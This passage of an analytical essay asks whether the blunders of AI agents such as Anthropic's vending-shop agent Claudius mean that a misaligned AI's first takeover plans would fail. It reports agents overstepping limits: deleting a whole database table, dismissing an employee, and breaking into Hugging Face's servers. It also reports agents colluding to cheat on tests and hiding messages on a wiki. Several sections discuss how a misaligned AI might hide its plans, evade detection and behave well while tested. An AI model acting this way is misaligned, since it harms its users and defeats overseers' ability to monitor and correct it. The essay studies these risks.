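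In Pitre and colleagues' results, for example, premature consensus also became less common when the agents could search for evidence. This may be because an agent that can cite a source has less reason to give way. If so, some of what looked like excessive readiness to agree was caused by a lack of facts. But a researcher who suspected that the agents were too agreeable might also have reduced the failures by making them more stubborn, and would then have concluded that the suspicion was right.

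Researchers can guard against this with control versions of the test. To test whether the cost itself helps, they can give some agents a reminder to think about costs that gives no figure, and others the cost of an unrelated product. If the reminder works as well as the figure, the agent knew the cost or could have found it. To check whether permission to refuse has only made the agent more suspicious, they can include fair requests and see whether it refuses those too, as the drug study did with its retrained models. These controls still rest on assumptions like the two about the cola, but they make some of those assumptions easier to check.

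### Claudius's discounts as a test case

An investigator could use this method to find out why Claudius resumed the discounts it had ended, because lost memory and trained helpfulness are both plausible causes and the investigator can change each separately. This would require the shop's logs and access to Claude Sonnet 3.7.

1. Find the announcement in the log, and check whether it was still in the context window when Claudius next gave a discount. If it had dropped out, look for it in the agent's notes.
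2. In a fresh conversation, ask the model whether a shop should give staff 25 percent off when 99 percent of its customers are staff. The question must not hint at the answer, because Claudius may have called the original objection an excellent point only to be agreeable. If the model sees the problem unprompted, missing knowledge and weak reasoning become less likely.
3. Restore the agent's record to the moment before that first new discount. Give it the customer's message 100 times and count the discounts.
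4. Do the same with a line in the record stating that Claudius has ended all discounts, then with a sentence telling it that it may refuse customers, then with both.
5. As a control, replace the line about discounts with one of the same length about an unrelated decision, such as which drinks to stock.

If the line about discounts stops most of them and the unrelated line doesn't, Claudius had probably forgotten or overlooked its decision, and step 1 should show which. If the line about discounts makes little difference but permission to refuse makes a lot, Claudius's readiness to agree is the better explanation. If neither works alone but the two together do, each fault was enough to cause the discounts, so fixing only the memory wouldn't stop them. The test covers just one reply because a recorded customer can't respond to what Claudius now says. To test whether Claudius would keep refusing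 through prolonged haggling, the investigator would need live customers or another model to play them.

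## What each explanation means for the argument that early plans would fail

Finding out from these tests why Claudius resumed its discounts would help Anthropic run a shop, but it would be relevant to a misaligned AI only if that AI had the same fault. It also matters whether greater intelligence would remove the fault, because the early-failure argument is meant to cover AIs far more capable than Claudius. Finally, a failed plan gives a warning only if somebody notices it.

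| Cause of the blunder | Would an AI that doesn't want to please people still have it? | Would more intelligence remove it? | Would people see the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Yes | Only where the AI could find the fact by looking, asking or working it out | Often, because the AI doesn't expect what goes wrong |
| Trained helpfulness | Only if the habit survives the change of aims | Not reliably | Probably, because an AI that gives in to people would also tend to answer their questions |
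| Lost memory | Yes, in the same kind of scaffold | Partly, though better software may matter more | Often not, because the AI may simply drop a plan it has forgotten |
| Weak reasoning | Yes | Yes, for the most part | Often at present, but less as AIs get better at judging what people will notice |

### Faults that a misaligned AI would share

Missing knowledge, lost memory and weak reasoning would affect a misaligned AI as much as an obedient one, because an AI's aims do not improve what it knows, how much it can remember or how well it reasons. An agent that wanted to harm PocketOS would have known no more about Railway's storage than the one that was trying to get past a login problem.

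Lost memory might hinder an AI more when it is hiding a plan. People can read an agent's notes and summaries, so the AI has to disguise the plan there or leave it out, and then risks losing track of it at the next compaction. It would no longer have this problem if it gained control of computers where nobody checked what it wrote.

Trained helpfulness, by contrast, would not make an AI with other aims give way, though such an AI might still be pleasant when that served its purposes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that an AI that wants influence in the world has reason to behave well while its developers test it, so that they will deploy it.

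Optimists can reply that the habit may persist whatever the AI's aims are. Helpfulness training changes the same network that does the planning, and training can affect behavior far beyond its examples, as it did for the retrained models in the drug study.

Project Vend provides some evidence that the habit of leniency can persist in a new role with tougher instructions. Anthropic reports that Seymour Cash, the AI manager, announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that no price could leave a margin below 50 percent, but still granted most of Claudius's requests for leniency.

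But Seymour Cash wasn't misaligned. Anthropic had changed its instructions, not its training. Misaligned aims would most likely come from training, which could also weaken the habit. And other Claude models showed little generosity in Vending-Bench 2, where they were instructed to make a profit. The habit may still persist in a misaligned AI, but the evidence is weak.

A habit of acting without checking might be more likely to persist, because it doesn't depend on wanting to please anyone. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents go ahead when unsure because current benchmarks make this their best strategy. If a test rewards finished tasks but not sensible pauses, an agent trained to score well on it will learn not to pause. The paper cites failures catalogued by Microsoft's security testers. In one, an agent asked to delete a particular record deletes the whole database table. In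 another, a manager asks for advice about an employee's poor performance and the agent dismisses the employee.

A misaligned AI with this habit might start on a plan before checking whether it could work, as the optimist expects. But developers want agents that stop when they should, because these blunders cost customers money. If developers succeed, a misaligned AI would also be better at waiting.

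Credulity, if it persisted, would also help people test AIs, because testers could tell a credulous AI that nobody was watching and see what it did. Carlsmith expects developers to put a lot of effort into provoking misbehaviour like this, in settings they are confident they can control. But newer models aren't reliably credulous, as Claude Fable 5.2's suspicions about its vending business showed.

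### Faults that more intelligence would remove

Weak reasoning is a lack of intelligence almost by definition, so a more intelligent AI would have less of it. For now, agents still reason badly enough to spoil ambitious plans. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents two machine learning research projects, with large budgets and almost no limit on how much computing the models could use. The agents did the engineering without help but did not produce papers good enough for a leading conference. They misjudged which feedback to act on, struggled to find new hypotheses when their first ones turned out to be false, and couldn't effectively abandon failing approaches.

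An AI with these weaknesses would probably fail at a takeover too, because its first approach is unlikely to work and it would have to find another. Two projects are a small sample, but most models have also done poorly in long business simulations. A better reasoner could overcome these weaknesses without being given new facts.

Developers can reduce memory loss with better software, and a more intelligent agent might take better notes. Neither requires the agent to learn more about the world. It is less clear that greater intelligence would reduce mistakes caused by trained helpfulness. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell for far more scams than the older Opus 4.7.

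Missing knowledge is the only explanation that can support the premise that thinking is no substitute for experience, and it can do so only where the AI could not easily get the facts, as with the garden centre's hailstorm. Carlsmith accepts that such limits exist, since an AI trying to improve itself or develop new technology might need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and could progress only as fast as real-world results came in.

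But an intelligent AI can also choose plans that depend less on facts it doesn't know. An AI that has done a company's accounts for a year knows who approves payments and which payments nobody checks. It learned this by doing its job properly, without first having to fail at a hostile plan.

In two recent collections of failures, agents often had the evidence they needed and didn't use it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 failed attempts by twelve models and found that the agent had mishandled evidence about what the task required in 72 of them:

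| What the agent did | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Replaced a documented rule with one of its own and defended it | 25 |
| Ran a check that showed the violation, but never fixed it | 21 |
| Repaired the reported case and left the underlying rule unmet | 11 |
| Followed the owner's mistaken belief against the records | 10 |
| Never ran the check that would have settled the matter | 5 |

Only the last row resembles the unopened stock list. The ten cases of following the owner's mistaken belief could be due to trained helpfulness or to poor judgment of the records. Most of the other 28 attempts ended in a breakdown, such as taking the same action over and over.

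*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through the records of failed runs. In 72 percent of these runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88 percent of those cases, or about 63 percent of all the failed runs. Missing knowledge is a more likely cause in the 28 percent whose records contained no such evidence.

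These figures probably understate how often agents lack knowledge in real jobs. Researchers usually make sure an agent can pass their test by putting the necessary evidence where the agent can find it. A real company may never have written down why an odd line of code has to stay.

Missing knowledge also doesn't always stop an agent. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after some of them had been given tasks they could not solve. Their missing knowledge seems to have been part of the reason they broke in. This counts against the premise that plans made without the necessary facts fail, although people did find out about the break-in, as the optimist would predict.

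The causes support different parts of the argument that early plans would fail. Weak reasoning and lost memory support its conclusion for now, because they would spoil the plans of a misaligned AI built on today's models. But they don't support its premise that thinking cannot replace knowledge. Weak reasoning even counts slightly against that premise, since better thinking would have prevented the blunder. Both faults will probably give less protection with each new generation of models and scaffolds.

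Missing knowledge could protect people for longer, but only if the AI had no easy way to get the facts unnoticed. Trained helpfulness supports the argument's premise and conclusion only if the misaligned AI keeps the habit.

### Whether people would notice

Many agent failures look like successes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied agents writing software and operating computers, and found that 83.5 percent of failed runs still ended on a step that looked correct. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs on security-related programming tasks and confirmed 170 failures that standard checks had missed.

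As far as anyone knows, these agents were not trying to hide their failures. An AI with a secret plan would try to hide its own, so people might notice even fewer of them. But people may still discover a failure that looked like a success at the time, when somebody later uses the software or counts the money. Some hostile plans would also fail because somebody noticed them.

Some causes of failure make it easier to notice than others. An AI that fails because it lacks a fact does not expect the result, so it cannot prepare to hide it. When the PocketOS agent deleted the live database, the company soon knew that something had gone wrong. An AI that forgets its plan may leave no trace of it, because it goes back to its ordinary work. A very agreeable AI might reveal its plan to anyone who asked, much as the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails admitted breaking her rule. An AI that reasons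 too weakly to plan well is likely to be bad at hiding its plan too.

People may also be slow to notice what agents are doing. CBS News reports that researchers found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI's agents on an obscure German wiki page, where some of the agents had discussed how to cheat on their tests. The messages began in May, months before anyone found them.

Even when people see a failure, they may not take it seriously. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened to kill users or report them to the police. The threats seemed funny because people knew Sydney couldn't carry them out, and they later seemed like a bug Microsoft could easily patch. This is a problem for the optimist, because the less competent an AI's first hostile plan is, the more likely people are to laugh at it.

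### How far a blunder should change our minds

The knowledge premise is that capable AIs in new situations fail because they lack facts that thinking cannot supply. A blunder is weak evidence for this premise if the agent would probably have blundered even if the premise were false. To use an invented number, suppose somebody thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the premise is true. An agent then takes over a shop and makes a serious blunder.

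Suppose that trained helpfulness, lost memory and weak reasoning each have a 37 percent chance of causing a serious blunder in such a trial, independently of each other. The chance that none of them does is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.25, so the agent has about a 75 percent chance of blundering even if the premise is false. Suppose also that, if the premise is true, missing knowledge independently has a 60 percent chance of causing a blunder. The chance of no blunder is then 0.25 × 0.40, or about 0.10, so the agent has about a 90 percent chance of blundering.

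Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence on the odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the premise is true / chance if it is false)

A belief of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the blunder multiplies those odds by 0.90 / 0.75, or 1.2, which raises the belief to only about 55 percent.

We can learn more by finding the cause of a blunder. Suppose researchers give the agent the missing fact and run the task again. If the premise is true, we assume this has a 60 percent chance of preventing the blunder. If the premise is false, we assume a 20 percent chance, because the agent may have lacked a fact it could easily have looked up. The table shows how the results would change belief in the premise. Its last row assumes that each of the other three causes has only a 2 percent chance of producing a blunder.

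| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Odds multiplied by | Belief in the premise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| A blunder, when the other causes are common | 1.2 | 55% |
| The same blunder, and the fact prevents it | 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 | 78% |
| The same blunder, and the fact does not prevent it | 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 38% |
| A blunder, when the other causes are rare | 10.6 | 91% |

Ten blunders would raise the belief to 86 percent only if they were independent, since 1.2 multiplied by itself ten times is about 6.2. But once Claudius has given away a few items, we should expect it to give away more, whether or not the premise is true. The number of news stories about blunders is an even poorer guide, because journalists rarely report on an agent that has an uneventful month.

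The same blunder is much better evidence that this particular agent is not yet ready to run a shop. Any of the four causes would make it unready, so we don't need to know which one led to the blunder.

### Whether people would learn enough

In 2025 and 2026, no author seems to have published the complete argument that agents' blunders mean a misaligned AI's first plans would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor come close by arguing that AI has to learn by doing, but Narayanan does not want safety to depend on an AI being unable to escape. The published debate is mostly about whether early failures would teach people enough.

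Carlsmith agrees with the optimists about weak AIs, which he thinks are easier to correct and worse at predicting when people will catch them. If misalignment is a real problem, he thinks people will plausibly see some of these AIs seek power and correct them. He thinks people might also contain a series of increasingly serious failures. Companies could recall products and governments could pass new laws, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the US to use less nuclear power.

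He argues against relying on this because people may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. For example, if developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. Some developers may also carry on despite the warnings, for profit or to keep up with competitors.

Carlsmith's other reason, the most relevant to agents' blunders, is that AIs will make fewer visible mistakes as they get better at predicting what people will detect, whether or not their aims have improved. People could then wrongly conclude that the earlier misbehaviour came from a lack of intelligence and that the new model is safe. He adds in a footnote that there might never be a period of obvious failures, because an AI that understands the world well enough to see the benefits of power may also understand the risk of getting caught.

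An optimist could answer that, to avoid getting caught, an AI would need situational knowledge, such as which logs people read and which alarms work, and could not deduce it from general principles. But an AI that knows it lacks these facts may wait and watch until it has them.

Carlsmith also points out that companies do not knowingly deploy AIs that are obviously useless or badly behaved. A misaligned AI with real influence would therefore probably have done well in its tests. Blunders in a trial shop are weaker evidence about such an AI, because its developers would already have rejected or retrained the models that blundered most.

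Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, are much more pessimistic. They do not deny that current AIs are clumsy, but they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not be, so a disaster that served as a warning would almost have to come from "a much dumber AI". They imagine a terrorist tricking such an AI into helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then say that the AI had been too dumb to see through the trick, and that the solution was to build smarter ones. Blaming a failure on weak reasoning or missing knowledge can therefore become an argument for making AI more capable.

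*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's anniversary, uses different evidence about agents from the book. It points to agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. It emphasizes how much the agents managed to do, whereas an optimist would focus on what went wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that warnings are of little use to people who cannot interpret them. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they describe the *Titan*, a submersible that OceanGate used to take tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. In 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate recognised this as an emergency, and the following year the *Titan* imploded, killing everyone aboard.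 Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in a similar position, because they can measure an AI's behaviour but have no theory for judging which measurements mean they should stop.

The comparison is fair for an agent like Claudius, whose blunders Anthropic has only tentatively explained. But researchers have already made some models less compliant by changing their activations or prompts. Nobody has shown that such methods would work on an AI that was trying to defeat them. A review in Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security, says the book does not settle what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

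Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from failures, but argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that they may not learn enough before an attempt they cannot repeat. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, even though its engineers had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that leaked into the feed lines during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky argues that tests on Earth could not have reproduced those conditions exactly.

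A commenter under the post quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Others replied that Yudkowsky does not deny this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough. One said the disagreement was about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will still apply to stronger ones.

That depends partly on why the weaker AIs fail. A missing fact may also stop a more intelligent AI, and people can try to keep that fact hard to obtain. But the next model may not make the same reasoning error. People would still have learned what the AI was trying to do, unless they dismissed the attempt as another blunder.
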